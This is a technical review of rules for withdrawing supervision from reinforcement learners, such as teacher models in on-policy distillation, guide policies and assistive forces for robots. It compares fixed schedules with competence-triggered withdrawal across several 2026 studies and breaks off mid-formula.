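# When to withdraw supervision from a reinforcement learner: fixed schedules and competence triggers

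## What it means to withdraw supervision, and the rules for doing it

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over an episode, which is one full attempt at the task.

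An untrained agent may never succeed by chance, which leaves it no success to learn from. *EFGCL* (Yoneda, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) describes this problem for a four-legged robot learning to backflip. Almost every attempt fails, so almost every state looks equally worthless, and the training signal shrinks towards zero. Agents built on language models have the same problem. They are often trained by comparing several attempts at one task, and *Guide, Then Let Go* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt fails, there is no difference between them to learn from. In other settings the agent would learn, but only by crashing expensive hardware.

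Researchers often give the agent in training (the learner) a supervisor, meaning anything that helps or protects it while it learns. Most want the learner to eventually manage without one. Withdrawing supervision means reducing it to zero, either at once or gradually. Withdrawal is premature if the learner still needs the supervisor, and late if the supervisor has already stopped helping. A designer can set the timing in advance or let it depend on how well the learner is doing.

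### Forms of supervision

The simplest form of supervision is advice about actions. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied a teacher that watches the learner and, in some states, tells it which action to take. The teacher and learner need only share a set of actions, so they can use different learning algorithms and represent the environment differently.

A teacher can also influence the learner's updates instead of its actions. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The term grows as the learner's choices move away from the teacher's, and a weight sets how strongly it affects training. The version for language models is called on-policy distillation. The learner writes its own attempt, and the teacher scores each token (a word or part of a word) by how likely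 the teacher would have been to write it. The teacher need not be larger than the learner. Huang and colleagues use smaller teachers, while Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RetireOPD*, use one of equal size that was trained with written hints the learner never sees.

A guide policy is a supervisor that plays part of the episode itself. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), an existing policy plays the first steps and the learner plays the rest. At first the guide plays nearly the whole episode, so the learner practises only the ending. The guide then plays fewer and fewer steps, and the learner takes over earlier until it plays from the beginning.

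Assistive forces support a simulated robot the way a coach supports a gymnast by hand. For the backflip, Yoneda and colleagues apply an upward force of 175 newtons at the front shoulders of an 18 kg robot for a tenth of a second. *HuMBLE* (2026) applies a force and a torque to the torso of a humanoid, and *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots* (2025) trains a second agent to supply the force.

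A safety filter checks each action that the learner proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), a filter searches for the smallest change to a robot team's proposed actions that satisfies the rules against collision. The robots carry out only the corrected actions.

These forms of supervision differ in how soon their removal can affect what the learner does. Setting a loss term's weight to zero changes the learner's later updates but not how it acts in the next episode. Removing a force, a guide or a filter changes the conditions under which the learner acts, so it can fail immediately. To avoid this, Yoneda and colleagues lower their force in small steps, which keeps the best policy at one level of help close to the best policy at the next.

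### Why supervision ends

A supervisor usually requires resources, makes mistakes or will eventually become unavailable, and any of these can be a reason to withdraw it.

The plainest reason to withdraw supervision is that it uses limited resources. Human learners have limited patience for advice, as Torrey and Taylor note, and some settings limit how much two agents can communicate. Supervision also takes computing time. For a team of 20 robots, the filter that Gadipudi and colleagues use takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available for each control decision. The learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

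Constant supervision from an imperfect teacher can also limit how good a learner becomes. Schmitt and colleagues measured this on a suite of 30 tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds, where a score of 100 marks human performance. Their teacher scored 39.7. A tenth of the way through training, a larger learner under a constant pull towards that teacher scored 40.0, while the same kind of learner with no teacher scored 31.1. By the end, the learner with the teacher had reached only 41.2, and the one without had reached 51.9. Yu and colleagues give an example of how this happens. In one household task, their learner cooled a tomato in the fridge and then carried it to the microwave, as the task required. The learner succeeded, but the teacher gave the move to the microwave a strongly negative score.

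The third reason to withdraw supervision is that the learner can come to depend on it, which also makes withdrawal risky. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated agent to reach a goal among obstacles while a safety filter corrected its actions. In tests on 1,000 random layouts, the agent succeeded in 98.8% with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. An agent that had never had a filter succeeded in 51.4%. Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes. First, the filter turns many different proposals into the same corrected action, so a dangerous proposal earns the same reward as a safe one and the learner comes to overvalue it. Second, the filter keeps the learner out of near-collisions, so the learner gets little experience of the situations in which it will have to save itself.

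A policy's dependence on its filter matters much less if the filter can stay. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) accepts the dependence for this reason, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and used under the same filter can, in the long run, perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. Withdrawal is then a choice, which Yang and colleagues make because a humanoid robot has little computing power to spare and its noisy sensors make a filter hard to run.

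### Five rules

A fixed schedule reduces supervision according to elapsed training time, whatever the learner has achieved. In *ATOD* (2026), for example, the teacher's weight falls linearly with the step count. *GIFT* (2026) compares an abrupt switch from teacher to reward, a shrinking weight, and a shrinking number of tokens that receive the teacher's feedback at full strength. A schedule need not remove the teacher completely, and *ATOD* allows a small weight to remain as an anchor.

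An advice budget is the maximum number of times a learner may receive advice. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) includes such a limit in its definition of a teaching task and leaves the timing to a separate teaching policy. With a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice in Pac-Man, where an episode can last 2,000 steps, a teacher that advises at every step could run out before the first episode ends. A teacher that waits for states in which a wrong move would have serious consequences could spread the same advice over many episodes. Torrey and Taylor found that equal amounts of advice had different effects on learning when given at different moments. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) also separates the timing of advice from the amount. Its learners all have a budget, but some ask as early as possible, while others ask at random, when uncertain or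 when a state is new to them. Using the budget as early as possible amounts to a fixed schedule, since the help then stops after a set number of steps.

A competence trigger depends on a measure of the learner's performance over the whole task. In Yoneda and colleagues' work, the assisting force drops by one hundredth of its original strength each time the robot passes a 60% success rate, so the robot has to pass a hundred times before it works unaided. Huang and colleagues withdraw the teacher when the learner's average success rate over the last five updates reaches the teacher's own. Yu and colleagues require both a success rate near the teacher's and a sign that the learner has stopped moving closer to the teacher's behaviour.

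Such a trigger can measure how well the learner performs with help rather than alone. The robot's 60% is its success rate while the current force is still applied. Uchendu and colleagues likewise evaluate the guide and the learner together before they shorten the guide's part. Huang and colleagues can measure the learner's own performance more easily, because their teacher only scores and the attempts they count are the learner's own.

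A per-state trigger determines in each situation whether the learner consults the supervisor. It is usually based on the learner's uncertainty, ideally its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little experience and would shrink with more data. A learner that is competent overall can still need help in a rare state, and failures there hardly affect its overall success rate. Requests should become less frequent as the learner gains experience, but the rule doesn't guarantee that they will stop.

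A help-seeking policy is a learned or tuned rule for choosing between acting alone and asking for help. The category overlaps with per-state triggers, since an uncertainty threshold tuned on past cases can serve as a help-seeking policy. A learned policy can take more into account, especially whether help would be useful. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) converts a cap on the number of requests into a penalty for each one, which the policy weighs against the chance of success with and without help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, train their policy on records of how useful past interventions were. They note that a robot that asks too often tires its operator, and one that asks too late may be impossible to rescue. Help-seeking policies often stay in use after training, so supervision may never end, and the aim is to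 use it sparingly. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, study a hard version of the problem in which the agent can interact with the expert only after training has finished.

### One-way and reversible withdrawal

Any of these rules must also cover what happens if the learner gets into trouble after supervision ends. Under a one-way rule, the supervisor never returns. Huang and colleagues withdraw their teacher permanently and leave to future work the option of bringing it back when the tasks change. A reversible rule allows re-engagement, the return of supervision after it has ended. Per-state triggers and help-seeking policies are reversible because an unfamiliar state can prompt a new request at any time, unless a budget has run out.

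Yu and colleagues tried re-engagement once, withdrawing the teacher at step 60, when both of their conditions held, and restoring it at step 90. The learner gained nothing from the teacher's return, and a learner that continued without the teacher ended up ahead. This supports one-way withdrawal for a learner that was ready, but it is weak evidence about a learner that lost its teacher too soon, when re-engagement would matter most.

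### A fast learner and a slow learner

Suppose two learners train on the same task with the same teacher, and each needs the teacher until it succeeds in 70% of its attempts. With the teacher's help, the fast learner reaches 70% after 20 updates to its policy and the slow learner after 100. The designer cannot know this beforehand and picks a schedule that lowers the teacher's weight linearly from 1 at the start to zero at update 50.

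At update 20 the weight is still 0.6. This is late withdrawal for the fast learner, because it no longer needs the teacher but stays under its influence for another 30 updates. If the teacher is imperfect, that influence now works against the reward. For the slow learner, the same schedule means premature withdrawal. The teacher's help falls to a fifth of its original strength by update 40 and ends at update 50, when the learner succeeds in, say, 40% of its attempts. The learner may still reach 70% alone, more slowly, or it may stall. Moving the end date does not solve the problem, because an earlier date hurts the slow learner more and a later one holds the fast learner back for longer.

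The numbers are invented, but real training runs vary in the same way. In one set of experiments by Huang and colleagues, the learner caught up with its teacher at update 52 on household tasks and at update 29 on both shopping and science tasks. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the learners stopped moving closer to the teacher between steps 50 and 90, depending on the model and the task.

A competence trigger set at 70% would release the fast learner at update 20 and the slow one at update 100, provided that it measures both success rates correctly. But suppose the trigger relies on a test of ten attempts and permanently withdraws the teacher after at least seven successes. A learner with a true success rate of 40% passes such a test by luck about 5.5% of the time. The trigger tests repeatedly and a single pass is enough, so over ten independent tests at a 40% success rate, the chance of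 at least one false pass is about 43%. If the false pass comes at update 50, the slow learner loses its teacher at the same time, and with the same 40% success rate, as it would have under the schedule.

With 100 attempts per test instead of ten, and the bar still at 70%, false passes due to luck would be very rare. But longer tests don't correct a measure that is wrong on average. If the slow learner succeeds 70% of the time with help and 40% without, a trigger that counts assisted attempts will release it too early, however many it counts. A trigger that relies on the learner's own predictions of success makes the same mistake if those predictions are too high. If a trigger instead underestimates success, for example by measuring the fast learner's 70% as 50%, it withdraws the teacher too late.

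The evidence therefore has to show whether adapting to the learner beats a well-chosen schedule, since beating a poor one proves little, and whether the competence estimate is reliable. On the first question, Schmitt and colleagues tried six linear schedules, with final scores from 50.3 to 60.8. An automatic method that adjusted the teacher's weight during training scored 56.9, better than three of the schedules and worse than the other three. On the second question, an estimate may rank likely successes above likely failures (discrimination) and still be far too high throughout. A trigger with a fixed threshold needs the level of the estimate to be right (calibration).

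## Experiments with language-model agents: set schedules against performance triggers

The most direct comparisons between schedules and triggers come from training language models to act as agents. In these experiments, the supervisor is a teacher model that scores the learner's words, and withdrawing it means reducing the weight of its scores to zero. Two methods published in September 2026 tie that weight to the learner's performance, while others set its schedule before training starts. All the learners are small open models, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

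### Learning when every attempt fails

Agents of this kind often learn from reward through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The learner attempts each task several times, usually eight. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An update makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero.

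On hard tasks, most groups of attempts initially contain no success. Huang and colleagues tested an untrained model with 7 billion parameters on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and it completed 0.26% of its tasks. At that rate, about 98% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

On-policy distillation gives the learner something to learn from in those groups, because the teacher scores every token, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the learner's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the learner gives it 0.1, the score is about +1.4 and training makes the token more likely. With the probabilities swapped, the score is −1.4. The training loss adds the distillation signal to the reward signal:

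L = L_GRPO + λ L_OPD,

where L_OPD is the distillation loss and λ is the teacher's weight.

The teacher has to know the task. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the learner stood at a sink with a lettuce it had to clean. A teacher trained to use written hints scored the word "clean" at −0.8, while a teacher without that training gave it −16.6, a score that would push the learner away from the correct move.

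The teacher also has to resemble the learner closely enough for its scores to be informative. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a teacher from a different model family. The teacher gave many of the learner's tokens near-zero probability, so the learner was penalized heavily for what it wrote without being shown what to write instead. On six mathematics benchmarks, a learner trained only on these scores averaged 25.7%, compared with 43.4% for one trained only on reward. In their method, the teacher provides the token it would have written.

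### GATS: a weight that follows the gap in success

Huang and colleagues call their rule gap-adaptive teacher scheduling (GATS). They first train the teacher on the task and average its success rate over its last five updates. The learner has to reach this average, M_T. For a 3-billion-parameter teacher, M_T was 0.74 on the household tasks of ALFWorld, 0.59 on WebShop and 0.33 on the simulated science experiments of ScienceWorld.

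During the learner's training, the rule averages the learner's success rate over the five updates before the current one. Leaving out the current update prevents it from affecting its own weight. This average, M_S, covers up to 640 attempts, which limits the influence of luck. The teacher's weight is then

λ = max(1 − M_S/M_T, 0).

At the first update the learner has no record, so M_S counts as zero and the weight is 1. With a reference of 0.74, the weight is 0.5 for a learner that succeeds 37% of the time and about 0.1 for one that succeeds 67% of the time. Once M_S reaches M_T, the teacher's supervision ends permanently, even if the learner's success rate later falls. The weight is already close to zero by then, so the change is small.

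Huang and colleagues chose this formula after measuring how much a teacher helps at different gaps. They used one teacher and eight checkpoints (saved versions) of a learner, each more capable than the last, and trained every checkpoint for 15 more updates, once with the teacher and once without. When the teacher's success rate was 41.3 points above the learner's, training with the teacher raised the learner's result by 14.1 points. At a gap of 9.6 points, it raised the result by only 2.2. When the learner was 0.8 points ahead, the teacher lowered the result by 3.0 points, and when the learner was 9.9 points ahead, by 20.8. Drawing a straight line between the results at the 9.6-point gap and the 0.8-point lead gives zero benefit at a gap of about 5 points, so the teacher may have stopped helping slightly before the learner caught up.

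This measurement does not clearly support triggers, because the benefit could depend on either the gap or training time. The more capable checkpoints had presumably also trained for longer, so the gap shrank as training time grew. Pairing the same checkpoint with several teachers of different ability would separate the two.

In the main experiments, learners trained for 150 updates. With a teacher of 1.5 billion parameters and a learner of 7 billion, GATS averaged 64.84% over five test sets. Training on reward alone averaged 52.97%. A learner whose teacher kept a constant weight of 1 averaged 39.11%, close to the teacher's own 40.89%. With either a larger learner or a better teacher, a permanent teacher still left the learner within half a point of the teacher's average.

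Adapting the teacher's influence without ever removing it did not help much. SOD, which does this according to how much teacher and learner disagree, averaged 42.14%. In a test with the 3-billion-parameter teacher, GATS also kept its advantage after Huang and colleagues counted the computing time for training and running the teacher. In the time taken by 150 reward-only updates, GATS reached a training success rate of 84.9% on household tasks, compared with 71.9% for reward alone.

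### GATS against tuned schedules

Huang and colleagues compared GATS with fixed schedules by changing only how λ varied during training. They kept the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the 7-billion-parameter learner and the number of attempts the same. The table gives success rates in percent. Its averages cover three test sets instead of five, so the GATS figure is higher here.

| Course of the teacher's weight | Household | Shopping | Science | Average |
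|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATS | 84.38 | 76.30 | 48.44 | 69.70 |
| No teacher | 63.02 | 61.20 | 38.02 | 54.08 |
| Constant | 55.21 | 61.20 | 18.49 | 44.97 |
| Constant, then zero after update 80 | 69.79 | 65.10 | 36.72 | 57.20 |
| Cosine curve to zero at update 80 | 71.35 | 71.09 | 44.01 | 62.15 |
| Linear to zero at update 80 | 77.86 | 68.75 | 44.01 | 63.54 |
| Linear to zero at update 60 | 76.30 | 68.49 | 45.05 | 63.28 |
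| Linear to zero at update 40 | 73.96 | 75.00 | 29.69 | 59.55 |
| Linear to zero at update 20 | 83.85 | 73.96 | 47.14 | 68.32 |
| Linear, ending when GATS ended | 82.55 | 65.89 | 43.23 | 63.89 |

GATS is 6.2 points ahead of a linear decline over 80 updates, but only 1.4 points ahead of the best linear schedule, which ends at update 20. Each score is the average of three tests of 128 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 1.4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

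Huang and colleagues object that they found the 20-update schedule only by searching, and that it does not transfer consistently across tasks. The table only weakly supports the claim about transfer. Of the four lengths they tried on every task, 20 updates was the best for household and science tasks and about one point behind the best for shopping. A designer who had tuned the schedule on household tasks alone would have picked it and done well on the other two. The objection about searching is stronger, since the search took four training runs per task and GATS needed one. But 20 was the shortest length they tried, and an even shorter schedule might have done better.

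The most informative control is the linear schedule that ended at the same update as GATS, 52 on household tasks and 29 on the others. It averaged 5.8 points less than GATS. The stopping point cannot explain the difference, because both learners had the same teacher for the same number of updates. Before that point, the linear schedule lowered the weight by the same amount at every update, while GATS kept it near 1 until the learner began to succeed. Huang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from adapting the weight, and that choosing the right moment to stop is not enough.

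But a fixed schedule could follow the same curve. To test whether responding to the learner matters, one could record the weights from one GATS run and replay them, update by update, for a second learner with a different random seed. If the second learner did just as well, the shape of the curve would explain the result, whereas worse performance would show that it helps to respond to each learner's own progress. Huang and colleagues did not run this control.

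The comparison also doesn't account for luck in training. Each method's three tests use the same final checkpoint, so they measure how much scores vary between tests of one learner, not between learners. The table suggests that variation between learners is large. On science tasks, linear schedules of 20, 40 and 60 updates scored 47.14, 29.69 and 45.05, and it is hard to see why 40 should do so much worse than both 20 and 60. On shopping tasks, the matched schedule of 29 updates scored 65.89, while schedules of 20 and 40 updates scored 73.96 and 75.00. That low score accounts for 60% of GATS's lead over the matched schedule. If it had been in line with its neighbours, the lead would have been about 3 points instead of 5.8.

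The schedule that stopped abruptly at update 80 scored lowest of those that ended. It had also applied about twice as much total weight as the linear schedule that ended at the same update, so either the sudden stop or the extra teaching could have caused the lower score.

### RetireOPD: two conditions for removing the teacher

Yu and colleagues instead hold the teacher's weight at 0.01, then drop it to zero in a single step. Their rule checks two conditions every five training steps and triggers the drop the first time both hold.

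The agreement condition holds when the learner has stopped moving closer to the teacher. Let K be the average token score over the last five steps. K is normally negative, and it rises towards zero as the learner comes to resemble the teacher. The rule computes the relative change

ρ = (K_now − K_before)/K_now

and requires it to be at least zero. If K rises from −0.20 to −0.15, ρ is −0.33 and the teacher stays. If K then slips from −0.15 to −0.16, ρ is about +0.06 and the condition holds.

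The success condition requires the learner's last two test results to average at least 90% of the teacher's success rate. On household tasks, the 3-billion-parameter teacher succeeded 79.7% of the time, so the learner had to average about 71.7%.

Yu and colleagues justify the agreement condition with a first-order argument, meaning one that considers a single, very small update. Let J be the learner's expected reward and D its distance from the teacher. Let g be the gradient of J, which is the direction that raises reward fastest, and h the gradient of D. An update of size η then moves the learner's parameters by η(g − λh), and the expected reward changes by approximately

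η(‖g‖² − λ⟨g, h⟩).

When the inner product ⟨g, h⟩ is negative, changes that raise reward also bring the learner closer to the teacher, so the teacher speeds up learning. When it is positive, raising reward means moving away from the teacher, and the teacher's influence reduces the learner's reward by ηλ⟨g, h⟩ at that update, a loss that removing the teacher avoids.

The rule does not compute ⟨g, h⟩. It tracks the distance D, whose rate of change is

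⟨g, h⟩ − λ‖h‖².

If D has stopped falling, this rate is zero or more, so ⟨g, h⟩ is at least λ‖h‖². Then either the teacher's pull conflicts with the reward, or h is close to zero and the teacher has almost no effect on the next update.

The converse does not hold. When ⟨g, h⟩ is positive but smaller than λ‖h‖², the teacher already reduces reward while the learner is still moving closer to it, so the rule can act late. The rule can also act too early, because noise may make D appear to stall, and because a teacher that slows the next update might still lead the learner to behaviour that earns more reward much later. The argument covers only one small step, so it cannot rule this out. Yu and colleagues add the success condition to guard against early exits, and it does not follow from the argument.

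They tested the rule with the 3-billion-parameter learner on household tasks, removing some of the rule's conditions and changing its thresholds. The last column below gives each success rate as a number of tasks out of the 128 in the test set.

| Rule | Exit step | Success rate (%) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success condition only | 50 | 89.0 | 114 |
| Both, success threshold 80% | 55 | 90.6 | 116 |
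| Both, standard thresholds | 60 | 93.8 | 120 |
| Both, agreement threshold 0.03 | 65 | 89.1 | 114 |
| Both, agreement threshold 0.05 | 75 | 91.4 | 117 |
| Both, success threshold 100% | 95 | 91.4 | 117 |
| Agreement condition only | 100 | 89.0 | 114 |
| Teacher never leaves | – | 82.8 | 106 |
| No teacher | – | 75.0 | 96 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that both conditions contribute, because removing either one lowers the success rate from 93.8% to 89.0%. The difference is six tasks, or 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points if the tests are independent, so a gap this large would often arise by chance. Runs with exits at steps 55, 65 and 75 solved four, six and three fewer tasks than the run with an exit at step 60, and those gaps could also be due to chance. The scores show no trend between steps 50 and 100.

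The difference between removing the teacher at step 60 and never removing it is more convincing, at 14 tasks, or nearly three standard errors. Yu and colleagues also trained learners of three sizes on both household and shopping tasks, and in all six cases the learner scored higher when the teacher was removed, by 2.3 to 11.0 points. Removing the teacher helped, but the data give little reason to prefer any particular step between 50 and 100.

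In the table, the teacher left at step 60 when both conditions were required, but at step 100 when only the agreement condition was. The agreement condition already held at step 60, so dropping the success condition could not have delayed the exit in the same training run. The two results must come from runs that developed differently, which means chance alone can move this exit by 40 steps or more. The test also does not show that the success condition prevents premature exits, which is its purpose, because the teacher left later in the run without it.

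The similar scores across thresholds weaken the case for having a trigger at all, although Yu and colleagues see them as a sign that their rule is robust. If any exit within a span of 50 steps works about equally well, a fixed schedule only has to end somewhere in that span. The learners in the study all stopped approaching the teacher between steps 50 and 90, so a fixed exit at step 75 might have worked for all of them. Yu and colleagues did compare their rule with a linear schedule, which gave a less steady training curve and a lower final success rate, but they reported no search for a good schedule length.

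Keeping the teacher too long also did much less harm in Yu and colleagues' experiments than in Huang and colleagues'. With a permanent teacher, Huang and colleagues' learners did worse on average than learners with no teacher, while all six of Yu and colleagues' learners did better. Yu and colleagues gave the teacher a hundredth of the weight and used teachers as large as the learners, and either difference could be the reason. When they raised the constant weight tenfold, the learner improved faster at first but finished lower. The timing of withdrawal should matter more when the teacher is weaker and its weight is larger.

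### Preset schedules and their sweeps

Researchers were comparing hand-set schedules with automatic ones before language-model agents existed. In 2018, Schmitt and colleagues compared six linear schedules with population-based training, which ranked in the middle of them. Population-based training runs several learners side by side and repeatedly replaces the settings of the weaker ones with altered copies of the best settings. It is adaptive, but it isn't a competence trigger because it responds to how learners compare with each other. As in the GATS comparison, a good schedule could perform as well as an adaptive method, but finding one took several tries.

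Experiments on more recent methods with preset schedules mostly test whether the teacher's influence should decline at all. *ATOD* gradually lowers the teacher's weight and raises the reward's. Across three learner sizes and two tasks, this schedule averaged 83.86%, compared with 74.09% for constant weights. Most of the difference comes from the smallest learner on WebShop, which reached 86.72% with the schedule and 49.22% with constant weights. In the other five cases, the schedule's average benefit was 4.2 percentage points.

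*ATOD* also includes a learner that trained on the teacher's scores alone for 80 steps and then on reward alone. It did worse than the learner with the gradual schedule. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withdrawing the teacher abruptly, because the learner also had no reward signal in the first half of its training.

Liu and colleagues lowered the teacher's weight linearly, reaching zero at step 200. Their learner averaged 45.6% on mathematics, compared with 44.1% when the weight stayed constant. They also compared training reward under four schedules. Their schedule ended with a higher reward than both the constant weight and a slower decline that lasted until training ended at about step 300. The fourth schedule also reached zero at step 200, but it started with ten times the weight and held the reward down early in training. Here too, two schedules with the same exit step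 gave different results because the teacher's earlier weight differed.

*GIFT* withdraws the teacher on a fixed schedule but uses the learner's current gradients to choose which tokens lose supervision. The teacher scores every token for the first 10 steps, then a linearly shrinking share that reaches zero at step 78 of 96. At each token, the method compares the directions of the gradients from the teacher and the reward, much as Yu and colleagues do for the learner as a whole in their argument. It first drops the tokens where the two conflict. In one analysis shown in the paper, by step 40 the teacher no longer influenced any of the conflicting tokens but still influenced 97.4% of the tokens with no conflict.

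*GIFT* varies both the exit step and the shape of the decline, using a model with 8 billion parameters and three sets of competition mathematics problems. Exiting at step 78 averaged 78.96%, compared with 77.46% at step 50 and 77.64% at step 90. Changing the length of the initial period or using a curved decline gave averages between 77.02% and 78.03%. All these averages fall within two points of each other, so they are weak evidence for step 78 in particular. Two of the three sets have only 30 problems each, and reliably solving one more of those problems would raise the average by 1.1 points.

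How the teacher's influence declined made a larger difference. Lowering the weight on all tokens equally gave an average score of 76.09%, 2.9 points below the method that drops conflicting tokens first and slightly below the 76.67% the model scored before this training. The benchmark is so small that even the 2.9-point gap is uncertain, but it suggests that a designer may gain more by choosing which parts of the supervision to remove first than by adjusting when it ends.

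Lee, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SEAD*, call their method competence-aware, but it uses a fixed schedule. They measure the difficulty of each problem once, using the untrained learner, and then introduce harder problems along a curve that depends only on the number of training steps. A second curve of the same kind changes the type of distillation loss, but the teacher remains throughout training.

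Lee and colleagues argue that a teacher's scores are mostly noise when the learner's attempt is incoherent, so teaching helps least on problems the learner cannot solve at all. In support, they found that starting with easier problems raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 59.18% to 63.38%. Their argument counts against GATS, which gives the teacher the most weight when the learner's success rate is lowest. Huang and colleagues, however, measured the largest benefit when the teacher was furthest ahead. The two findings are compatible if a weak learner needs the teacher most but can use its help only on tasks within reach. GATS cannot separate those tasks from the rest, because it applies the same weight to every task.

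### Abrupt and gradual exits over repeated runs

Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, trained ten separate learners for each technique, which gives a better idea of how much results vary. The learners are small neural networks, rather than language models, and they defend a simulated computer network. The teacher is an earlier agent that had trained for 100 episodes. The study compares abrupt and gradual withdrawal for several forms of teaching but does not test a competence trigger.

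When the learner's loss included the teacher's advice, it made no visible difference whether the advice ended on a set schedule or a performance trigger. Both groups of learners matched the teacher by about episode 20. Learners without a teacher took until about episode 110 to reach the teacher's level and until about episode 180 to catch up with the other learners.

By contrast, when the teacher restricted which actions the learner could choose, the learner performed well from the start, but its performance fell noticeably as the restriction ended. With a gradual exit, the reward fell from about 50 to about 40 before recovering. Tholl and colleagues judged the gradual exit the best balance between a strong start and a smooth transition. They also tried a looser restriction, in which the teacher picked out part of the network and the learner chose among several actions there. These learners,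 who had already been making some of the decisions themselves, performed worse at first, but their performance fell less when the teacher left.

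## Experiments in simulated control and robotics: guide policies and assistive forces

Guide policies and assistive forces act during the episode, so designers usually withdraw them in small steps. They have to decide when to take each step, how large to make it, and whether the help must end by a set point in training. The experiments show that guides and forces often help, but few test the withdrawal rule separately from the help.

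### Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning

Uchendu and colleagues explain why a guide helps by using a task that works like a combination lock. At every step one of two actions is correct, a single mistake makes success impossible, and the only reward comes at the end. An untrained learner picks actions at random and opens a 20-step lock about once in a million attempts. If a guide plays the first 19 steps correctly, the learner succeeds in half its attempts and soon learns the last step. The guide then stops after 18 steps, and the learner has only one new step to learn.

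Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning has the guide play for h steps, where h starts at the average number the guide needs to finish the task. The designer divides this number into equal stages. The method tests the guide and learner together at regular intervals and lowers h by one stage when their result reaches a threshold.

In the experiments this threshold was relative. The average of the last few tests had to come within a set tolerance of the best earlier average. A learner with consistently poor results can also move on, because the rule only checks that performance has not fallen too far below its earlier best.

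Uchendu and colleagues varied the tolerance in one maze task, with a single training run per setting. Averaged over three ways of smoothing the test results, the final score was 70.4 with no tolerance, 69.9 with a tolerance of 5% and 54.5 with 15%. They attribute the drop to learners leaving stages before mastering them, a small-scale case of premature withdrawal. This evidence is weak, because runs with the same tolerance differed by up to 29 points.

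They also tried a variant that draws h at random for every episode, so the guide's average share stays the same until training ends. They compared the two on six maze tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and three tasks for a simulated robotic hand. They trained each guide on recorded data, and less data generally meant a weaker guide. The table averages normalized scores from 20 training runs per task, after a million steps of practice. In the last column, the policy trained on the recorded data continued to practise without a guide.

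| Tasks | Recorded steps | Shrinking guide | Random guide | No guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Mazes | 10,000 | 29.6 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Mazes | 100,000 | 69.0 | 56.3 | 26.5 |
| Mazes | 1,000,000 | 83.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| Hand | 100 | 8.2 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Hand | 1,000 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| Hand | 10,000 | 16.4 | 25.0 | 16.4 |
| Hand | 100,000 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 41.3 |

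On the mazes, the shrinking guide did better than the random guide at every data size, and its lead was largest with 10,000 or 100,000 recorded steps. On the hand tasks, the random guide led at the three smaller sizes. Most of its lead at 10,000 steps came from a task with a door, where it scored 22.3 and the shrinking guide scored 4.3. With the most data, learners without a guide did best on the hand tasks, but the guided learners had started from scratch, which may explain part of their deficit.

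In a third set of tasks, a simulated arm had to pick up objects. It learned faster at first with the shrinking guide than with the random guide, but the final results were close. When the arm had to pick out a particular object, it succeeded 54% of the time with the shrinking guide and 53% with the random guide if the guide had learned from 20 demonstrations. With 2,000 demonstrations, the figures were 52% and 57%.

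Uchendu and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come mostly from the useful states the guide reaches, and less from the order in which the learner encounters them. The hand and grasping results fit this explanation. The maze results suggest that the order, or eventually withdrawing the guide, also matters. The two variants differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects.

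The comparison also does not include a guide that shrinks on a fixed schedule, which would have shown whether the performance tests were worth running. The paper's mathematical guarantee covers a simplified method of that kind, which spends the same number of rounds on each stage and runs no tests.

### A guide that shrinks at random

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning*, object to both variants. When h shrinks in stages, the learner suddenly has to start from unfamiliar states. For a falling rocket, the starting states of two stages may not overlap. An on-policy algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's attempts, may then lose what it has learned. Drawing h at random avoids these jumps, but throughout training the learner rarely starts from the task's real starting point, which slows its progress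 on the task it will eventually face alone.

Their alternative draws h at random between zero and an upper limit, and gradually lowers the limit to zero. The limit starts at 18 steps, so at first the learner plays the whole episode about once in 18 attempts. This share grows as the limit falls, and each mixture of starting points overlaps heavily with the one before. The limit is 18β, where β starts at 1 and changes after every update according to

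β ← max(β − α·1[P ≥ 0.3], 0).

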